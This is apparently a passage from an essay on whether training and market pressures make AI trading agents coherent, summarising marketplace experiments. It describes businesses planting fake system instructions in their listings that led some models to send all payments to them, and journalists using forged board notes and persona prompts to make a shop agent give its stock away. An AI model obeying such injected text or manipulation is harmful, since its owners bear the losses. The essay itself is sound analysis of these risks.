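A single author usually stays fairly consistent within one text, so pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text in line with what came before. This may be why models' answers tend to agree with their earlier ones in the same chat. Gu and colleagues started a new chat for each question to avoid this effect.

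Pretraining covers almost every subject, including minerals that an agent will never trade, but it treats inconsistency as an error only when the text itself is consistent. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models have similar utilities because they learned from overlapping data. If so, the models may rank outcomes coherently mainly because people broadly agree on the rankings, such as preferring less poverty to a kayak, and not because incoherence ever put the models at a disadvantage.

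### Training on scored tasks

Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned high scores. Training can penalize even small losses because it can include a huge number of attempts. Suppose a circular trade lowers the score by 1 point and luck typically moves it by 20. The accumulated loss matches the typical effect of luck after 400 attempts, which would take 400 years for a firm with one result a year.

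Training penalizes waste only if the waste lowers the agent's score. If an agent gets full marks for booking any trip under $1,000, it can waste $20 switching hotels until it is back at the first one, spend $940 in total, and still get full marks. If the score fell with every dollar spent, training would penalize the $20. Pass-or-fail software tests leave similar room for waste, as do a firm's targets for "acceptable" performance.

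Scoring the whole attempt can also reward bad habits along with good ones. If the agents that find the best flights also swap hotels needlessly, training may reinforce the swapping. Similarly, a retailer with excellent locations can expand and carry its wasteful purchasing into new stores.

What a model learns on scored tasks may carry over to unscored ones, because the same network handles both. The people in *Rationality spillovers* similarly applied the lesson of a money pump to hypothetical choices. But reinforcement learning itself doesn't penalize a model if the learning fails to carry over. The models that Ford and colleagues tested were finished products but still gave conflicting answers about hotel rooms.

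### Whether long tasks require coherence

Training on long tasks might reduce inconsistency more than training on short ones. If a habit spoils one step in 500, an agent has a 98% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake, but only a 14% chance of completing 1,000. An inconsistency that barely matters in short tasks could therefore ruin long ones. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that, in 11 families of models, agents able to do a task sometimes failed because they gradually drifted from the sequence of steps that successful attempts shared.

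*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post about Hägele and colleagues' work, points out that AI companies are putting considerable effort into building systems that reliably solve hard problems over long periods. A commenter on the post argues that solving new problems requires a system to stay coherent through long chains of reasoning. Agents also train on many kinds of task, so a general habit, such as comparing the total cost of a plan with the cost of doing nothing, might be easier to learn than a separate rule for each. Such a habit could protect the agent in situations it has never encountered.

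This is a strong argument that agents will become coherent within a task, but a weaker one that they will be coherent across tasks. To finish a 1,000-step task, an agent has to keep to the same goal throughout. But if training scores each task separately, two runs of the same agent can undo each other's work. On Monday, one run might pay to switch from supplier B to supplier A for faster delivery, and on Tuesday another might pay to switch back for lower prices. Both could get full marks, even though the company has paid for two switches and is back with its original supplier. The firm with two washing machine plants had the same problem.

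Zhou and Ackerman's work hints that training has its strongest effects where developers can easily measure success. *Do LLMs have desires*, a post about the research, reports that urging models to try harder improved their essays but not their results on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. This may be because training had already brought out the models' best work where answers are easy to score and left more room for improvement where they aren't.

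In the same LessWrong discussion, the *Hot Mess* team replied that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but put no meaningful pressure on the split between bias and variance. This doesn't count against the argument from long tasks, because an agent that makes fewer errors of both kinds will waste less whatever the split.

A more serious objection from the same discussion is that a capable agent can often limit the damage from its incoherence. It may gain more by pursuing its goals despite being incoherent than by working to become consistent, which is close to Bales's view. Another commenter observes that Google is far more capable but less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees.

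Training on long tasks will probably remove inconsistencies that regularly disrupt those tasks. Contradictions between an agent's separate runs may last until developers start scoring weeks of its work as a whole. Developers will have more reason to do so as companies give agents whole jobs instead of single tasks.

### Which models developers release

Developers also choose which version of a model to release, and will reject one with poor average scores or an embarrassing failure, but they could easily miss a small inconsistency. If a model succeeds at 80% of the tasks on a 500-task test, chance typically moves its score by about 1.8 percentage points. To detect a 1-point difference between two such models with reasonable confidence, a developer would need to test each on about 12,800 tasks, or fewer if both models attempt the same ones.

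An audit that tests directly for contradictions would be much more sensitive. Ford and colleagues found contradictions by asking each model 4,500 questions, and a developer could do the same for any product with a price. The audit could also include situations that never came up in training. But the developer has to decide to run it, and releasing the best of three versions won't help if all three have the same flaw. A developer who wants an agent with incomplete preferences, as Thornley proposes, might even reject the most coherent version.

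### Which models customers buy

Customers use models in situations that developers never tested, so customers may encounter inconsistencies that training missed. But they mostly penalize obvious failures, such as a booking for the wrong city, rather than small losses, such as a dollar a week wasted at the gym.

Many customers also want a model to adopt their tastes rather than have firm tastes of its own. Models' willingness to pay for hotel features rose when Reusens and colleagues described the user as a business traveller whose company was paying, and fell when they described the user as a student on a tight budget. A model that adapts in this way can appear inconsistent across customers and still serve each of them well.

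Ford and colleagues suggest that people who build systems on top of these models could choose one partly for its self-consistency. Whether consistency is worth paying for depends on the stakes. Suppose a travel company makes 10,000 room bookings a year at about $550 each, and its model's inconsistencies waste an average of 40 cents per booking. If a perfectly consistent model costs 50 cents more per booking, the company would save $4,000 in waste but pay an extra $5,000, so it should keep the inconsistent one. If it books $5,500 conference packages instead and the waste grows in proportion, to $4 per booking, the consistent model would save it a net $35,000 a year.

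## What happens when AI agents trade with other AI agents

The travel company's booking agent can waste 40 cents a booking even if nobody at the hotels knows that its choices are inconsistent. If the hotels also use AI agents, one of them might notice the inconsistency and take much more. People rarely seem to run money pumps on each other, but AI agents could have more reason to.

### Why an AI agent might run a money pump

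Finding an inconsistency in someone's preferences takes work. A trader might have to ask about all 45 pairs of 10 goods to learn whether a customer's preferences among them contain a cycle. At two minutes a question and $30 an hour, a human salesperson's time would cost $45, and most customers would leave long before the end. An AI agent might ask the same questions for a cent each, and another AI agent might answer them all.

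A way to exploit an agent's preferences is also worth more if many customers use copies of that agent. Suppose a trader spends $1,000 to find a series of swaps that takes 5 cents from each copy of a popular shopping agent. The trader would lose almost the whole $1,000 if the swaps were used on one copy, but would make a $49,000 profit from a million copies, and no single owner is likely to investigate a missing 5 cents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly warns in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into outcomes nobody wants.

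Faster trading also raises the cost. An agent that makes one trade a minute can complete a cycle of three trades 480 times a day. At the dean's price of $60 a cycle, this would cost it $28,800.

Another trader also has to try to exploit the agent, but a developer can train a program to do this. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Zheng (2026) trained an arbitrageur, a market manipulator and a trader that follows the crowd in the same environment, and defined each by what its training rewarded.

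The same features also help the victim. An agent can keep a complete record of its trades and notice when it is back where it started with less money. Its developer can repair every copy at once. If a million copies are worth exploiting, several traders may find the same weakness and undercut each other. This kind of competition protected Laibson's impatient consumer.

### Bad bargains

An agent can do badly in a trade without having incoherent preferences. Suppose a seller's agent would accept any price above $30 for a bicycle, and a buyer's agent would pay up to $80. If the seller's agent settles for $38 when a better negotiator would have got $65, its owner misses out on $27 but is still $8 better off than without a sale.

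As long as the agent keeps valuing the bicycle at $30, no trader can buy it and sell it back at a profit, because the agent will sell only for more than $30 and buy only for less. To lose money this way, the agent would have to sell the bicycle for $38 and then buy it back for $65. People tend to make the opposite mistake of asking more for something than they would pay for it, as the students who bid for bets in laboratory auctions did. This can make them miss good trades, but it protects them from selling something and buying it back for more.

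An agent that ends up worse off than if it had never traded may still be coherent, because someone may have deceived it. The loss is evidence of incoherence only if the agent knew what it was getting.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they hoped to buy and how their agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents advertised and haggled in the company's Slack workspace, and the employees couldn't step in.

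Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and people exchanged the goods from its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000. Participants answered a survey about all four markets before they learned which one counted and how the four differed.

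Every version offered the same items, so Anthropic could compare how the two models did with them. On average, Opus sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was only $12. People with Opus also made about two more deals each. Anthropic cautions that these price gaps could be overestimates if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

One participant was selling a lab-grown ruby. Opus asked for $60, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer bargain the price down to $35. In another case, one person sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

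These look like bad bargains rather than money pumps. Haiku had the right information about what it was selling but set its prices too low. With the same preferences and a higher opening price, it would probably have earned more. Even the strangest purchase, a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned, may have happened simply because the first snowboard never came up in a short interview.

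Agents also gave away information that a careful negotiator would have kept private. The bicycle's buyer had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and in one of the markets this agent advertised that it had up to $100 to spend. Telling agents to bargain hard didn't help much. Aggressive sellers got higher prices, but almost entirely because their owners had asked for more in the first place.

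The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a split that chance could easily produce. But a sample this small could miss a real difference. If 65% of all such people preferred the Opus results, a survey of this size would show it convincingly only about three times in ten.

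### Agents that misunderstand their owners

Anthropic's next market, *Project Swap* (2026), tested whether agents could identify what their owners wanted. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for something they would enjoy. Each person also ranked 10 books so that Anthropic could compare their ranking with the agent's.

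Agents' rankings of the ten books agreed with their owners' on 61% of the 45 pairs, where guessing would get 50%. That means a typical agent was wrong about 17 or 18 pairs. Its preferences were still coherent, since a ranking from first to tenth can't contain a cycle, but it would trade away a book its owner loved for one its owner would never finish.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. More consistent agents wouldn't have fixed this, but a longer conversation with each person might have. When Anthropic reran the markets with different models and instructions, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

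### Agents that know each other's preferences

A trader has to know its victim's preferences to run a money pump. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents this knowledge and studied how they used it. The paper tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, mostly by having copies of the same model trade with each other.

In one game, two agents swap two kinds of goods. Suppose agent A values an X at $1 and a Y at $4, and agent B values them the other way around. A starts with the Xs and B with the Ys. If they swap two for two, each gains $6. If A gives only one X for two Ys, A gains $7 and B gains only $2, so their total gain falls from $12 to $9. In one recorded conversation, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 agreed to the even swap when each knew only how the other ranked the goods. When each knew the other's exact values, they agreed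 to the uneven one.

Exact values had very different effects on different models. The table shows the total gains as a share of the largest possible total.

| Model | Knows the other's ranking | Knows the other's exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

The two models that already traded well used the extra knowledge mainly to compete for a larger share, while the two weaker ones made better trades overall. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, good swaps were harder to find, so knowing exact values helped nine of the ten models.

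When GPT-6 Sol's agents knew each other's exact values, the one with the better opportunity to take a larger share did so, and the other lost about twice what the first gained. But in the example, B is still $2 better off than without a trade. Erdogan and colleagues gave each agent a fixed value for every good, so neither had circular preferences for the other to exploit. The experiment shows that agents use knowledge of each other's preferences to drive harder bargains, but it couldn't show whether they would run a money pump.

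Coherent preferences can even make an agent easier to exploit. In another of the games, a buyer and a seller bargain over one item. In the shortest version, one makes an offer and the other accepts or refuses. With exact values, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the gains when they made the offer and 0.4% when they responded to it. An expected-utility maximizer that cares only about its own gain would accept 0.4%, because refusing would get it nothing.

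In a third game, buyers and sellers both did worse when they knew each other's exact values. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price, and a pair traded only if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Suppose an item costs a seller $40 and is worth $60 to a buyer. If the seller asks $45 and the buyer offers $55, they trade at $50 and each gains $10. If each knows the other's value and tries to take nearly all of the gain, the seller might ask $58 and the buyer offer $42, so they don't trade and neither gains anything. With this knowledge, Claude Opus 5.5's agents made only 64.1% of the possible gains, down from 94.6%, and Grok 4.7's made 62.1%, down from 97.4%. The agents missed these gains without being exploited or having inconsistent preferences.

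### Deals that are worse than no deal

Some agents agreed to trades that left them worse off than walking away. When Claude Sonnet 5 bargained over a single item and knew only its own value for it, it tried to accept such an offer in 8.9% of negotiations. The rate was 5.6% when it also knew whether a price that suited both sides existed, and zero when it knew the other side's value. It could have recognized these bad offers without the extra information by comparing the price with its own value.

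A trader could profit from such mistakes without studying anyone's preferences. If 5.6% of copies would agree to pay $10 too much, a trader who approached 1,000 of them would collect about $560. This isn't strictly a money pump, since the same agent would refuse the offer most of the time. But the owner still loses $10 whenever an agent accepts, and because making offers costs little, even rare mistakes are worth looking for. The owner could prevent them with a few lines of ordinary software that block any price above a fixed limit.

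In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found similar mistakes when nine models haggled over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, and the seller's agent also knew the wholesale cost. Some buyers spent more than their budget, some offered more than the retail price, and some sellers accepted less than the wholesale cost. Paying more than the retail price is a dominated strategy when the agent could have paid the retail price instead.

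In the same study, Zhu and colleagues varied how much money the buyer's agent had. For a laptop that sells for $1,000 and costs the shop $700, the budget would have been $1,200, $1,000, $850, $700 or $560. Agents with larger budgets gave in sooner, and those with smaller budgets got bigger discounts on the same products, although every agent had instructions to get the lowest price it could.

Part of this difference arises because a buyer with $700 can't agree to pay $900. But a buyer with $1,200 has no better reason to accept a price of $950 than a buyer with $1,000 does. If an agent gives in sooner just because it has more money, its losses will grow with its wealth, so being rich will protect it less. The models in this study are old, and newer ones may be less influenced by their budgets.

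### Fast answers and false claims

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger simulated market built at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. In one version, the customers' agents looked for Mexican restaurants that served particular dishes and had features such as live music. These agents could search, ask the restaurants' agents questions, and pay for the offer they chose.

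Every model favoured whichever offer arrived first, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. The customers' total benefit also fell when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three. It dropped by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to do very little reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

An agent that always takes the first offer will choose restaurant A over restaurant B one day and B over A the next, depending on which answers faster. Stopping at a good enough offer can be sensible when waiting for a better one takes effort, even if the resulting choices look incoherent. In this market, waiting had no downside for the customer, so taking the first offer was harmless only when the later offers were no better.

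Suppose a customer values a meal at $40. One restaurant offers it for $30, and a minute later another offers the same meal for $20. An agent that takes the first offer pays $10 more than it had to, but the customer is still $10 better off than without the meal. Someone could turn this habit into a money pump only by charging the agent to switch each time a new offer came in first, and the simulated market had no way to do that.

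Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses lie in their descriptions. They invented awards and customer reviews, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or inserted fake system instructions to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored almost all of this. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and the fake instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

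A fake award can fool a buyer with perfectly coherent preferences. The fake orders are more direct, because they make an agent pay without offering it anything it prefers. Bales argued that exploiters usually have easier methods than money pumps. A dishonest restaurant that can take every payment with one paragraph of text has little reason to work out a customer's preferences.

### Shops that gave away their stock

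People have also talked AI agents into giving things away. In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let a Claude agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026).

Anthropic then moved the experiment to the Wall Street Journal newsroom. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that nearly 70 journalists chatted with the agent, Claudius, and twice persuaded it to cut every price to zero. Claudius also approved a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By the end it had lost more than $1,000.

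On one occasion, the journalists showed Claudius forged board meeting notes suspending the authority of the AI agent that supervised it. This was deception, since a shopkeeper with coherent preferences could also have believed the notes and acted as Claudius did. On the other occasion, they persuaded Claudius to embrace its "communist roots." This gave it no new information about its stock or customers, but seems to have changed its goals.

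The second trick comes closer to a money pump than anything in the other experiments. Claudius bought goods, gave them away during its communist phase, and went back to selling with less money and less stock. If it wanted to make a profit both before and after that phase, it was exploitable for the same reason as Laibson's impatient consumer, who changed her mind overnight. The people who funded the shop bore the loss, and Claudius could have continued for as long as they kept paying.

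### A direct test

None of these experiments was designed to lead an AI agent round a circle of trades. Researchers could do this much as Chu and Chu did with people. They would first ask an agent to choose between many pairs of goods until they found three that it preferred in a circle (A to B, B to C, and C to A). They would then give it one of the three and some money, and repeatedly offer to swap the good it had for the one it preferred, for a small fee.

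An agent that stopped after paying three times would have lost very little, but one that kept paying until its money ran out would show that incoherence can be as harmful as people fear. The researchers could give some agents $10 and others $10 million to see whether richer agents tolerate more rounds. They could also hide the record of past trades, or use a different trader for each offer, since an agent may stop only if it can see the pattern.

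A developer could get a first estimate of an agent's vulnerability to exploitation without offering it any trades. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) studies how much a trader could extract from a buyer, given only a record of prices and purchases. The paper points out that such a record shows wasted money as well as vulnerability, so a company would have reason to check its purchasing agent's records even if the agent had never encountered an exploiter.

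### Losses that nobody notices

Anthropic had to run the same market four times and compare 782 deals to measure a gap of two or three dollars. An ordinary owner sees only one price for each purchase and doesn't learn what a better agent would have paid. Suppose luck typically moves a price up or down by $10. After about 17 purchases, an average loss of $2.45 per purchase would add up to as much as the typical total effect of luck, but only someone who knew each item's normal price could calculate that loss.

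When an agent overpays, the seller keeps the difference and so has a reason to hide the waste, unlike when a factory burns fuel for nothing and no one gains. A seller who discovers the weakness will probably stay quiet, as the banks did when their customers paid unexpected fees. The agent's developer might not hear about the weakness for years, and has little reason to look for it if the owners cover the losses.

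Owners who do notice will want an agent that gets better prices. If Haiku loses them $2.68 on a sale, they will switch to something like Opus, whether or not its preferences are more coherent. Its preferences may be more coherent anyway, since Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences. But an agent could negotiate very well and still have circular preferences among goods that its trading partners haven't thought to offer.

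### How market rules change the pressure

Market operators could make losses easier to notice. An operator sees every deal, so it could tell the owner of the ruby that similar stones had sold for $65 that week. If it also published average prices for each model, customers could compare agents without running four parallel markets. Developers would then lose sales when their agents lost money, and would have more reason to find out why.

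Other rules prevent the losses. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) surveys many kinds of market, including batch auctions, which collect orders for a short time and then carry them out together. If everyone in a batch trades at the same price, an agent that buys and sells the same item gets its money back, and a seller gains nothing by answering first. But prices take longer to reflect new information.

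A trusted mediator could also help. Erdogan and colleagues used a mediator that looked for the trade with the largest total gain and let either agent refuse it. With this mediator, exact values led to nearly ideal results. But the mediator has to know everything an exploiter would want to know, so the agents' owners must be able to trust whoever runs it.

A market could also charge for rejected offers. If the fee were 10 cents, a trader who asked about all 45 pairs of 10 goods would pay up to $4.50. That is too much if the answers are worth 5 cents, but trivial if the trader can use them on a million copies of the same agent. The market could ban such traders if it could identify them. Shahidi and Rusak expect AI agents to make it cheaper to verify identities and enforce contracts, which would help with a ban.

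In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider a "sandbox economy", an agent economy kept partly separate from the human one. They warn that without deliberate design, agents will probably end up trading in markets closely connected to the human economy. A well-sealed sandbox would protect people from their agents' mistakes, but if an agent could lose only tokens that buy nothing outside the sandbox, its owner would have little reason to fix the agent.

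Rules that prevent losses therefore also remove the pressure to become coherent. An agent with circular preferences could trade safely in single-price auctions for years, then start losing money when its owner sends it to buy from sellers who quote each customer a different price.
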